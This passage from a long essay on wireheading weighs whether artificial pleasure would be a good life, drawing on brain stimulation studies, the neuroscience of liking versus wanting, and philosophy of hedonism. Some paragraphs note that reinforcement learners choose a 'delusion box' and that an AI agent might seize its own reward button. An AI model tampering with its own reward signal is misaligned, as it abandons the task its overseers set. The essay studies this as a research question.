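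A later case, which Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986, involved no such investigator. The patient was a woman with a thalamic electrode for chronic pain. Surgeons had found that septal stimulation relieved pain in some patients, but the relief varied and didn't last, so they tried other targets, including the thalamus, according to *Single Electrode Deep Brain Stimulation with Dual Targeting at Dual Frequency*. The woman, who Taylor mentions had a history of addiction, discovered that the electrode also gave her erotic pleasure. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and wore a sore into the finger she used on the dial. Sometimes she begged her family to keep the device from her, and then demanded it back.

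She evidently enjoyed the current, but when she asked her family to hide the device, she was judging the life it gave her to be a bad one. A defender of wireheading who counts her hours at the dial as evidence in its favour must also take those requests into account as evidence against it.

### Liking and wanting

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career distinguishing "liking" from "wanting", which early researchers treated as one thing. He puts the words in quotation marks because he means brain processes that can occur without conscious feeling.

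Experimenters measure wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward or how much of it the animal consumes, and they measure liking by watching the animal's face. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, trickled a weak sugar solution into rats' mouths through a tube for a minute and scored the video frame by frame. A rat that likes the taste rhythmically sticks out its tongue or licks its paws, while one that dislikes it gapes, shakes its head or rubs its chin. Human infants and other primates make many of the same faces. Because the sugar arrives whether or not the rat does anything, the test doesn't depend on how much the rat wants it.

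*On the physiology of jouissance*, a 2013 paper relating this research to psychoanalysis, reports that interfering with the chemical messenger dopamine doesn't change these reactions to sugar, though many people still think of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, but they still lick their lips when sugar is placed in their mouths. In people, raising dopamine isn't enough to produce pleasure.

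Opioids, which include heroin and the brain's own painkillers, do affect liking, but only in some parts of the brain. Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug into rats at many points in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain. In a spot of about one cubic millimetre, the drug tripled the signs of liking for sugar. In a similar spot further back it reduced them, and elsewhere it made no difference. Yet injections at every site, including the one where the drug reduced liking, made the rats eat two to eight times as much as usual, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015).

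The 2026 experiment found another such hotspot, in a region that receives signals about smell. Three different drugs increased liking there, but none did when the researchers injected them a little further to the side. The rats made no pleased faces after the injection until they were given sugar, so Murata and Berridge describe the effect as enhancing a pleasure that a taste has already triggered. A wirehead needs pleasure without any trigger. The cleanest method of increasing pleasure in a rat still requires sugar, though the result doesn't rule out untriggered pleasure, since a rat might feel good without licking its paws.

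According to Berridge, an animal can work for something it doesn't enjoy because dopamine systems give certain objects and cues a pull, which he calls incentive salience. Normally this pull adds urgency to the pursuit of things that are also pleasant or useful. Stimulating these systems electrically can give a lever the same pull, and each press may then renew the urge to press again without producing any pleasure.

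Something similar happens in people. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes cocaine addicts who worked for infusions of the drug at doses too low to feel, and chose them over infusions of salt water. In another experiment he describes, thirsty volunteers saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. They poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it than people who had seen neutral faces, but rated their mood no higher.

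On this account, the rat that ran the maze in 12 seconds had certainly learned to want the current, and the rat that crossed the grid wanted it badly. Neither experiment measured liking, but the rats may still have felt pleasure. Olds estimated that his electrodes excited cells at least half a millimetre away in every direction, a region about the size of one of Berridge's hotspots, so a single electrode might easily have produced wanting, liking or both.

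A comparison of heroin and cocaine in *Wirehead Hedonism* suggests that dopamine drives frenzied reward-seeking. Rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin keep taking it but still eat and sleep. With unlimited cocaine, which acts on dopamine more directly, they do almost nothing but take the drug, lose up to 40 percent of their body weight and die within a month.

### "Are wireheads happy?"

The blogger Scott Alexander brought this research to LessWrong in 2010 with a post called "Are wireheads happy?" He answered that they might not be, because someone could have electrodes implanted in their brain and feel an overwhelming desire to keep the current on, but no pleasure.

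He thought that wanting and liking also diverge in everyday life, though less severely. After one Pringle he badly wanted another, though the crisps hadn't become any tastier. He loved every moment he spent writing a novel, but he could so rarely make himself sit down to it that he never got past the second chapter. If wanting and liking diverge this easily, people's choices are a poor guide to what they enjoy. An AI that watched the rats and concluded that they were happy would be mistaking wanting for liking.

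Alexander did not conclude that liking should always take priority over wanting. An AI that gave people only what they liked would still be wireheading them, though with a better-placed probe. One commenter on the post knew the research on happiness fairly well and took it to recommend long walks, meditation and fewer grand ambitions. The commenter found that life unappealing and preferred getting what they wanted to being happy. Another, who had read thousands of pages of the same research and was living by its advice, was astonished by that choice. Two people prove very little, but their disagreement is some evidence against step 4 of the argument for wireheading, which predicts that this kind of knowledge should push people the same way.

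### Patients with modern electrodes

Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes connected to a battery-powered stimulator, is now an established treatment for tremor and an experimental one for severe depression. Euphoria is usually an unintended effect. In one case that Koivuniemi and Otto discuss, the physiologist José Delgado and his colleagues were trying to treat a reserved man's epilepsy. When they stimulated his caudate nucleus, he became friendly and talkative within 30 seconds, then told jokes and sang loudly for about two minutes. The euphoria faded after about ten minutes. The team repeated the stimulation in further sessions, and there is no record that he had agreed to have his mood changed.

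Surgeons now sometimes watch for a reflexive smile when testing an electrode during an operation. Some of the targets for depression were also used in the rat experiments. *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2015) lists the nucleus accumbens and part of the medial forebrain bundle, the pathway where rats pressed fastest. Taylor notes that in 2006, depressed patients reported that their heaviness and emptiness disappeared as soon as the current came on. However, results across psychiatric conditions have been mixed, and The New York Review of Books mentions thrifty patients who became compulsive gamblers and elderly ones overwhelmed by a greatly increased libido. Both effects look more like excessive wanting than excessive happiness.

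Some patients ask for more stimulation than their treatment requires. In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety whose happiness rose as his doctors increased the voltage in his nucleus accumbens. He asked for a somewhat stronger setting so that he could feel happier at home. Doctors who grant such a request are no longer treating a disease, and they risk side effects for the sake of a better mood, but if they refuse, they have to explain why a patient's happiness should stop at the level they consider normal. Taylor argues that if it is good to raise a depressed person to the average, it is hard to see why the average should be the limit.

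I find this man's request better evidence for the value of artificial pleasure than anything a rat has done.

He had felt several settings, could compare them, and was talking about his life as a whole instead of reaching for a button. But he asked to be happier while living at home, not to give up everything else for permanent bliss.

### Versions that someone might want

Compulsive lever-pressing is therefore not evidence that anyone has found the best life, but it isn't evidence against wireheading either. A defender can agree that the rat is a poor example of wireheading and propose a better form. To be a fair candidate, that form would have to be enjoyed and not merely craved, last, and offer more variety than one sensation repeated for ever.

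Andrés Gómez-Emilsson tried to design such a life in *Wireheading Done Right*. He distinguishes fast euphoria, the excitement of stimulants or of expecting good news; slow euphoria, the calm of opioids or a hug; and spiritual euphoria, which concerns how a person sees the big picture. Drugs fail as a route to any of them because the brain adapts, so each dose does less and withdrawal brings on the opposite feeling. He thinks electrodes seem to avoid this problem, but they can lead users to neglect food, sleep and children. Even a sustainable supply of fast euphoria would be dangerous, because it reinforces whatever a person is doing. Methamphetamine users, for example, can spend tens of hours on one repetitive task.

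His solution is to keep the brain's tendency to counteract euphoria but redirect it, so that each kind of euphoria would temporarily dull itself and make the next kind easier to reach. He imagines two people, Link and Leona, who wake with an intense zest for work, turn to strange and creative states in the afternoon, and sink into deep relaxation at night. They never feel compelled to stay in one state, and they keep learning. He also wants such people to keep an accurate picture of their surroundings and be useful to others, partly because he fears that minds indifferent to their own feelings would otherwise outcompete them.

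Nobody has built anything like this, and Gómez-Emilsson expects it to take billions of dollars of research. His closest evidence that bliss can last is a set of mood reports from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who chose from 176 words to describe how they felt. People who picked "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in pleasant moods for unusually long. This may have more to do with the kind of people who pick those words than with how to make the feeling last.

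David Pearce, the philosopher behind *Wirehead Hedonism*, wants to use genetic engineering to raise the range within which moods vary. After good or bad news, people's moods return towards a set point, and he would move that point far higher. People would live on gradients of well-being, with some days better than others but none bad. In Taylor's example, good food would still cheer a person up and a stubbed toe would still bring them down a little. This is hardly wireheading, since events would still cause people's feelings. Those feelings would also still help people decide what to do, which they couldn't if people felt equally wonderful whatever happened.

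Ruth might well accept Pearce's offer, and perhaps Leona's life too, because she could take either and still finish the boat with her brother. So her acceptance would not show that pleasure was all she wanted. To find that out, the AI would have to offer her slightly more pleasure for giving up the boat, her brother and her accurate picture of the world, which is the exchange that denisbider's argument from efficiency requires.

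## Whether everything people want comes down to pleasure

If Ruth only ever wanted the boat and her brother for the pleasure they gave her, she has no reason to refuse slightly more pleasure in exchange for them.

In June 2011 a LessWrong user called muflax argued roughly this, and asked whether anyone could give a reason why wireheading would be bad. muflax had collected the arguments against it and found none convincing. People said they "valued" things outside their own heads, but muflax couldn't see how they knew this, or how they would notice if they were wrong. They might be like someone who mistakes indigestion for the Holy Ghost. On muflax's account, people predict which activities will bring a rewarding feeling, try them, and drop the ones that don't. If muflax wanted something and got no such feeling from it, the obvious conclusion would be that muflax had predicted badly.

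Raoul589, commenting on denisbider's post, argued that when someone claims to value exploration, their brain is merely responding to it with a "yay", and that they know even this only from how it feels to explore or to consider exploring. Raoul589 thought everything people value comes down to a "yay", and so suggested altering the brain to produce it as often as possible.

Together, these comments make a serious argument for psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. The argument is that people learn what they value only from their feelings, and that they often stop wanting something when the feeling goes, as when a depressed person loses interest in music. The theory that people want the feeling explains both observations without supposing that they also want something else.

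The argument confuses how people know what they value with what they value. A driver knows how much petrol is left only from the gauge, but she wants petrol in the tank and would gain nothing by gluing the needle to "full". One commenter answered Raoul589 with a similar case. If you saw the commenter about to fall off a cliff, they would want you to satisfy your desire to save them by pulling them back, not by having your brain adjusted until you believed you had.

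Raoul589 also treated the feeling of considering something as interchangeable with the feeling of having it, but for wireheading the two can be opposites. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that pleasure is one of the ingredients of desire. When a person imagines a plan, brain networks respond to the imagined result with pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how the person represents it. His earlier book *Human Motives* (2024) bases a form of hedonism about motivation on this idea, with pleasure as the common scale for comparing options. But people need not believe that the option they choose will bring them pleasure later, and the book allows for genuine altruism and a sense of duty.

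This is probably the best scientific version of the "yay", and it doesn't imply that people would choose wireheading. A woman who recoils when she imagines herself on the wire has an aversion to it, however much pleasure she expects. When a commenter said that their brain said "boo" to the idea, Raoul589 replied that this would convince nobody whose brain didn't. That is true, but anyone predicting what people would choose has to count their negative reactions as well as their positive ones.

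### Butler on food and stones

The English clergyman Joseph Butler attacked psychological hedonism in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for things such as food, honour or another person's good. He observed that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on an existing desire for food.

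A football supporter is overjoyed when her team wins because she wanted it to win. Her neighbour, who doesn't care about football, gets nothing from the same result and can't share her joy just by wishing to feel it. Butler concluded that a person with self-love and no other desires could not be happy, since there would be nothing for them to enjoy getting.

Butler also considered the reply that people always please themselves when they satisfy a desire, because the desire is their own. In that sense, a man who ruins himself to save a friend acts from self-love, and so does a man who ruins himself for revenge. Butler thought this was just an odd way of talking. We would still need separate words for these men and for someone who coolly calculates his own advantage.

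Sober (1992) objected that Butler's premises are about what people want, whereas hedonism is about why they want it. A man may have to want bread in order to enjoy eating it, but still want it only because he expects to enjoy it. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, examines two replies and rejects both. He still thinks the stone argument is valuable because it blocks the popular inference that, because getting what we want pleases us, pleasure must be all we desire for its own sake. The example of the football supporter shows why this doesn't follow.

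Butler's claim that there could be no pleasure without an earlier desire is also too strong. The smell of a bakery can delight someone who wasn't hungry, and an electrode in the right place might give pleasure to a person who had never wanted the current. His argument suggests that many ordinary pleasures, such as those of winning and discovering, exist because people wanted something other than pleasure, but it doesn't show that wireheading would be unpleasant or that nobody could want it.

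### The discovery pill

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls hearing the futurist Greg Stock predict that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be and said he would therefore make sure never to take one, and each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

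Yudkowsky took the news that the pill supplied more joy as a warning, though he should have welcomed it if joy were all he wanted. He doesn't deny that people tend to do what makes them happy, but he points out that a person can care about several consequences of an action. When he takes ibuprofen so that he can finish writing a blog post, he values the relief both for itself and as a means to the post. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence people ever care about, not just that it is usually present or even usually the most important.

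Yudkowsky also says he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. His intuition is that full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. A hedonist can therefore explain why he wants the joy, but not why he turns down the pill.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky had stopped asking questions too early, and that if he values discovery and other people don't, it must be because valuing it makes him happy. But one can also ask why people value happiness, and the hedonist has to stop there too. Another commenter doubted that the pill would work, because the user's mind would feel for the accomplishment, like a tongue feeling for a missing tooth, and find nothing. If so, the pill would also have to make the user believe they had discovered something, and a person might refuse it only because they dislike being deceived.

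A case about other people avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a father buys life insurance for his children, and signing the policy gives him a pleasant feeling of having done right by them. If he wanted only that feeling, a pill that produced it would be better, since he would save the premiums, even though his children would be left with nothing. Most fathers would presumably be appalled by the offer of such a pill, including those who wouldn't mind a harmless illusion about themselves.

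### Two beekeepers

muflax could reply that the father learned to care about his children through pleasure, and that this must be what he is after. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse here. On inferential hedonism, all of a person's ultimate desires are about their own pleasure and pain. On reinforcement hedonism, ultimate desires can be about anything, but the mind strengthens them only through their association with pleasure and pain. A girl who loved afternoons among her grandfather's hives may grow up wanting bees to thrive. Pleasure caused this desire, but the desire is about bees.

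In muflax's discussion, one commenter illustrated the difference with an imaginary machine built to make paper clips. The machine could rewrite its own estimate of the number of paper clips to an enormous figure, but it wouldn't, because it would predict that rewriting it would produce no paper clips. muflax replied that the answer depended on the machine. A cruder one that responded only to its internal reading, like a thermostat, would change the reading. muflax saw no evidence that people were the more complicated kind.

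In a simple model, two beekeepers, Nora and Sam, know the same facts and make the same accurate predictions. A season of beekeeping produces 40 units of reward signal in each of their brains. The reward signal is whatever the brain uses to strengthen behaviour, and here it stands in for pleasure, although the two may not match exactly. Nora and Sam could instead wear glasses that show them flourishing hives after the real bees have died and make them forget they are wearing glasses. This would produce 60 units. Or they could use a wire that produces 1,000 units and involves no bees.

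Sam picks the plan with the highest predicted signal, while Nora picks the plan her present values rate highest. She gives a plan 40 points if the bees survive, plus *w* points per unit of signal, where *w* is how much she cares about the signal for its own sake.

| Plan | Sam's score | Nora's score, *w* = 0 | Nora's score, *w* = 0.01 | Nora's score, *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bees | 40 | 40 | 40.4 | 44 |
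| Wear the glasses | 60 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Take the wire | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Sam takes the wire. Nora keeps the bees if *w* is 0 or 0.01, and takes the wire if *w* is 0.1. Her choice switches when 40 + 40*w* equals 1,000*w*, at *w* = 1/24, or about 0.042. When *w* is 0, she knows as well as Sam does that the wire would produce 1,000 units, so she isn't refusing out of ignorance about the signal.

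*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2013) drew this distinction for artificial agents. Nora's glasses resemble the "delusion box" of Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, a device that lets an agent increase the reward it observes. In 2011 they showed that reinforcement learners, programs built to collect as much reward as possible, will choose to use the box. Hibbard described agents that instead score the state of the world as their own model represents it, and gave examples that don't delude themselves. He thought he worked this way himself. He said he avoids becoming addicted to methamphetamine because he predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. He added that such an agent needs an accurate model, since a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. Nora could likewise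 take the wire by mistake if someone convinced her that it would keep her bees alive.

The time at which an agent scores its options also matters, as Tomasik (2014) suggested. Suppose that the wire would rewrite Nora's values so that being on it scored 5,000 points, far more than anything else. It still scores nothing by the values she has when she decides, with *w* at 0. Tomasik expected that sophisticated agents would mostly judge beforehand and so avoid wireheading, but he wasn't sure, because he had heard of AI programs that had wireheaded themselves.

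### Why people do not simply pursue reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, distinguishes weak and strong wireheading drives in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He defines the weak drive as wanting "a higher reward, other things equal". Someone with the strong drive wants higher reward and cares about nothing else. Sam has the strong drive, and Nora has the weak one whenever *w* is above zero. Byrnes thinks almost everybody has the weak drive and hardly anybody has the strong one.

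This is very plausible, but even a weak drive can be enough to make someone take the wire. Nora's drive is weak when *w* is 0.1, and she still takes it. If *w* were 0.01, she would take a wire that produced more than 4,040 units, provided each extra unit counted for as much as the last. If the signal's contribution levelled off at 30 points, she wouldn't take any wire. People's ordinary liking for pleasure therefore doesn't tell us whether they would refuse an enormous amount of it.

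Byrnes explains how someone like Nora could come about even if reward shapes every desire she has. He pictures the brain as an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. Whenever a reward is larger or smaller than the agent's desire for the thing, the demon adjusts the desire to reduce the gap. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts the desire for whatever the agent happens to be thinking about. Suppose Nora's desire to keep bees starts at 0, the reward is 40, and the demon closes half the gap each season. Her desire rises to 20, then 30, then 35, and approaches 40.

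Then Nora reads a book about neuroscience and learns that beekeeping pleases her by way of a certain signal in her brain. Her desire for bees already matches the reward, so the demon has nothing to do. She gains a new belief but no new desire. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". In his example, a child learns that candy is rewarding, later learns about the neural signals involved, and still wants candy. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly claims that rewarding an artificial agent for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever makes it notice and fetch rubbish, but need not make it value reward.

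But if Nora spends one season on the wire, she gets 1,000 units where her desire was 0, and the demon raises the desire to 500. From then on she wants the wire more than the bees, by 500 to 40. Byrnes says addiction works roughly this way, and observes that people become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want his desires to change in that way. He also imagines a man in the middle of a long and successful campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed.

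Wei Dai wanted people to know how bliss feels before they rejected it. In the model, Nora can't learn this by experience without also coming to desire bliss. muflax could say that her season on the wire corrected her, because she had desired bliss far less than she enjoyed it. Byrnes's disarmament campaigner would say that it had merely changed her.

One of Byrnes's views also partly supports muflax's view. He thinks that the longer this kind of learning goes on, the more closely desires match reward, including any loopholes in the reward system. The pessimist in his *Self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs* describes a machine that gives out cookies when some random thing happens, such as a wispy cloud appearing. You wouldn't start wanting clouds. If you could open the machine, you would take the cookies and never think about clouds again. By analogy, an artificial agent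 would seize its own reward button.

The example is a good one, but even here you want a cookie, a thing in the world. Most people who know that cookies act on the brain don't ask for the brain signal instead. The question for wireheading is whether friends and bees are like the clouds or like the cookies. People give up the clouds as soon as they see a shortcut, but most don't give up their friends when someone describes the wire to them. muflax would expect them to give up their friends if they tried the wire.

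In an online exchange with Byrnes, another writer argued that this arrangement is fragile, because a slightly cleverer agent that has learned to want a button pressed will notice the wire behind the button, and then its own reward circuit behind the wire. Byrnes agreed that wireheading attracts anyone who tries it, as an addictive drug does. But he replied that an agent decides whether to try it based on the desires it already has, and an agent that thinks the button is the best thing in the world has no reason to short-circuit it. Neither writer wants to take cocaine. The other writer concluded that learning from reward can't be the whole explanation in humans and that evolution must supply the rest.

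In *Evidentialism about Reward* (May 2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes another explanation, which treats reward signals as evidence. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but it is the distance that matters, not the light. Similarly, he argues, the mind uses reward signals to estimate a quantity he calls basic value, which is what it is trying to obtain. A signal from an electrode would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and people can discount it once they know where it came from. Reflection can also change a desire directly. In his example, he wants a doughnut, then wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

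He prefers this to two other accounts. In the first, reward is an innate signal triggered by things like food and sex. Science and love are then just ways of obtaining the signal, and the ideal life is pressing a button that triggers it. In the second, reward is the achievement of goals people have acquired. It is then hard to explain how people acquired those goals, since learning a new goal seems to require a goal to learn from.

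The comparison with an illusion works against muflax only if basic value is something other than pleasure. If basic value is pleasure, a wire that produces real pleasure creates no illusion. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as whatever quantity regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. His theory shows how a creature that learns entirely from reward could reasonably refuse the wire, but it doesn't show that humans are such creatures.

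### If pleasure is getting what one wants

Another argument for wireheading starts from the desire theory, the view that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, argues that the best version of this theory is the same as the best version of hedonism. If he is right, someone who rejects hedonism for the desire theory may still end up defending wireheading.

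Heathwood's argument depends on his definition of pleasure. He holds that a person is pleased about something for its own sake exactly when they want it for its own sake and believe at that moment that they have it. He argues that the best hedonism counts pleasures of this kind, and that the best desire theory counts only wants that a person has now and believes to be satisfied now. Without that restriction, a desire theory would imply that your life goes better when a stranger recovers from an illness, even if you only once hoped for the recovery and never heard about it. With pleasure defined in this way, the two theories count the same things.

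Heathwood answers the obvious counterexamples well. He once wanted Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child, but hated them when he got them. He says he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, so he never wanted it while he was having it. His wife once gave him a massage he hadn't been wanting, and he enjoyed it. He says he began to want the sensations as soon as he felt them. Carruthers thinks pleasure should explain desire, rather than the reverse. He finds it unclear what it could mean to want something you know you already have. It can't always mean wanting it to continue, because people take pleasure in finishing an onerous task and rarely want more of it.

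If Heathwood is right, Nora's score is the total strength of the desires she believes are satisfied minus the total strength of those she believes are frustrated. As a beekeeper, she might have satisfied desires with a total strength of 50 and frustrated ones of 10, for a score of 40. On the wire, she wants the sensation with a strength of 90 and knows she has it, but she still misses her bees with a strength of 30, for a score of 60. If the wire also removes her desire for bees, she scores 90. The theory therefore again favours wireheading, along with denisbider's plan to change the preferences of people who object.

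Heathwood allows that his theory could include a truth requirement, under which pleasure in something real counts for more than pleasure in an illusion. Nora's pleasure from the glasses would then count for less, because she would believe that the dead bees were alive. Her pleasure from the wire would not be discounted, because she wants a sensation and really has it. He also describes a version in which some things are more worth wanting than others. That version could rule out the wire, but only by holding that a sensation is a poor thing to want.

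However, Heathwood's theory is about what makes a life go well. He says it doesn't rest on the "dubious psychological claim" that people ultimately desire only pleasure. It couldn't, because it also counts desires for other things, such as bees. Nor does he appeal to what people would want if they were better informed. He complains that desire theorists invoke such idealized desires whenever they meet a difficulty, and he denies that satisfying them must be good for someone who doesn't actually have them. So even if the wire would give Nora the better life on his theory, it doesn't follow that she wants it now or would want it on reflection.

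Sumner (1996) notes in *Welfare Happiness Ethics* that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the best-known early utilitarians, held that people desire only pleasure. Sidgwick rejected that claim, although he believed that only pleasure is good in itself. These views are consistent. He could tell the mother who refuses bliss for her children's sake that she would be better off accepting it, without supposing that she secretly wants to.

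## The argument that stated values are signals to other people

A mother who turns down bliss for her children's sake also makes a good impression on anyone who hears about it. According to the signalling theory, the purpose of her refusal is to make that impression, whether or not she knows it. Economists studied how employers choose whom to hire and worked out when such signals succeed.

### What makes a signal believable

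Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. Applicants can't change some of the things the employer sees, such as their age. They can change others, such as their education, by putting in money, time and effort, and Spence called these signals. In his example, half the applicants might produce 1 unit of value and the other half 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it is harder for the less productive applicants. The money, time and unpleasantness of each unit of education add up to 1 for them and a half for the others.

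Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After subtracting the cost of the education, a less productive applicant who gets it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the lower wage, while a more productive one ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the more productive applicants get educated, so the employer's rule identifies them correctly. The signal works only when the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, because everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one. A signal separates two kinds of people only if it is worth sending for one kind and not for the other. Spence added that people getting an education need not think of themselves as signalling.

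Giving up pleasure for one's friends can work the same way. Suppose Hannah is a reliable friend, Theo disappears when things get difficult, and people who have just met them can't tell which is which. Being trusted as an ally would give either of them 10 units of pleasure. The group trusts anyone who gives up enough free weekends to help the others mend a roof or look after a sick parent. Theo loses 5 units for each weekend he gives up, while Hannah loses only 2 because she cares how her friends are doing.

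| Weekends required | Hannah's net gain | Theo's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | −5 |
| 6 | −2 | −20 |

If the group requires one weekend, both of them help and the group learns nothing. If it requires three, only Hannah helps, and if it requires six, neither does.

Refusing an actual wire could be a strong signal of this kind. By refusing, Theo would give up nearly everything he wants, while Hannah would give up pleasure but keep her friends. If wires were available to buy, people might reasonably judge each other by who bought one.

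But nobody sells wires, so Hannah and Theo can say "I would refuse" without giving anything up. Both of them will say it, so the group can't use it to tell them apart. Once the group realises this, it should stop giving them credit for saying it.

Statements that are easy to make can still be informative when people deal with each other repeatedly. Spence deliberately left out people who are in a market often enough to build a reputation for honesty. Friends do build such a reputation, and Theo's friends will remember if he promises to help with the roof and doesn't turn up. But they can't check what he would do with a machine that doesn't exist. Accepting also sounds bad, and that alone might lead him to say he would refuse. This is social desirability bias, and surveys can test for it.

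### Deceiving oneself to convince others

The usual answer to this difficulty is that lying convincingly is hard. A liar may hesitate, fidget or look uncomfortable. In 1976 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection favours some self-deception, because people who don't know their own motives can't give them away. *Weaving, Bending, Patching, Mending the Fabric of Reality* (2013) quotes his phrase for what betrays a liar, "the subtle signs of self-knowledge".

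Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, added two other benefits. Self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of keeping up a lie, and they may face less retribution if somebody discovers the truth. On this theory, Theo sincerely believes that he would refuse the wire, so he sounds just like Hannah.

However, Theo gains from sounding like Hannah only while there are enough people like her. If everyone who talked this way were like Theo, listeners would eventually notice that such people make no better friends than anyone else. So the theory can explain some refusals as sincere mistakes, but it seems to work only if some other people mean what they say and are right about themselves.

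It is also hard to show that any particular refusal involves self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) minimally defines self-deception as seeming to hold a false belief, because of some motive or emotion, despite evidence against it. Theo's belief fits this definition only if he would take the wire and has some evidence that he would.

Experiments give the general theory moderate support. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) gave people a persuasive task and measured their persuasiveness and their bias in processing information. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), describing this research in *Deception and self-deception*, write that the wish to persuade others can bias how people gather information and distort what they believe.

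In Schwardmann and van der Weele's own experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in Munich. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of a group of four, and was paid under a scheme that rewarded honest estimates. Those who had been told about the €15 gave an average of 62.0 percent, and the others gave 57.8 percent. This difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard if one leaves out one control participant, who estimated 5 percent. But the difference was larger, 60.8 against 54.4 percent, when the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 people.

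They also tested whether confidence persuades. Before the interviews, each contestant received a hint about their result that was right three times in four, so some became more or less confident by luck. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points. At that rate, the 4 to 6 points people gained by expecting to persuade would have raised an interviewer's estimate by one or two points. In some sessions the interviewers first read a short tutorial on spotting liars. The results from those sessions suggest that confidence no longer influenced them, but a failure in the randomization makes this hard to interpret.

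Soldà, von Hippel and two co-authors (2020) also found that people overestimate their performance when they expect to persuade others. When these people could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news.

These experiments are about beliefs that have a right answer, whereas wireheading is about what people value. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) came closer to testing values. It surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at international competitions, where the organisers assigned each debater a side at random 15 minutes before the debate. By the time the debate began, the debaters were more likely to believe facts that helped their side, and more confident that its case was the better one. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour made little difference. But when debaters were asked to divide money between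 a neutral charity and one connected with the topic, there was only weak evidence that they favoured their assigned side. Overall, the effects were about a fifth of the size found in laboratories.

The debaters may also have changed their minds without any self-deception. Someone who spends 15 minutes thinking of arguments for open borders may find them convincing. Schwardmann and colleagues found that such one-sided preparation partly explained their results. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They paid some people to write persuasive messages and others only to summarize the arguments for one side. If people deceive themselves in order to persuade, the first group should change their own minds more. Zhang and Rand concluded that self-persuasion does not imply self-deception, and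 they gave the published paper that title (*Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, 2025).

According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier objects to the concept of self-deception because he thinks no part of a person deliberately fools another part. *Self-Deception Beyond Speculation*, a review of the experimental research, says that much of the literature is speculative and that concrete evidence is scarce.

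The wish to impress others plausibly shifts people's sincere beliefs by a few percentage points. The argument for wireheading needs a much larger effect, in which the wish to look loyal makes most people sincerely refuse what they want most.

### Hanson on hidden motives

The economist Robin Hanson and his co-author Kevin Simler argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* that hidden motives are at work nearly everywhere. When his colleague Tyler Cowen asked for a quick figure in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), Hanson estimated that "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour in a rich society is ultimately some kind of signalling.

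Hanson described the book's method in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Why we have to lie to ourselves*. For each area of life, he and Simler take the reason people usually give, collect facts that don't fit it, and look for a motive that explains those facts better. For example, people say they go to college to learn, but Hanson used to sit in on classes at Stanford without registering or paying, and nobody minded. The final year of college also raises a person's pay about three times as much as other years do, though students don't learn more in it. These facts make more sense if a degree mainly shows employers that someone is clever, hard-working and willing to conform.

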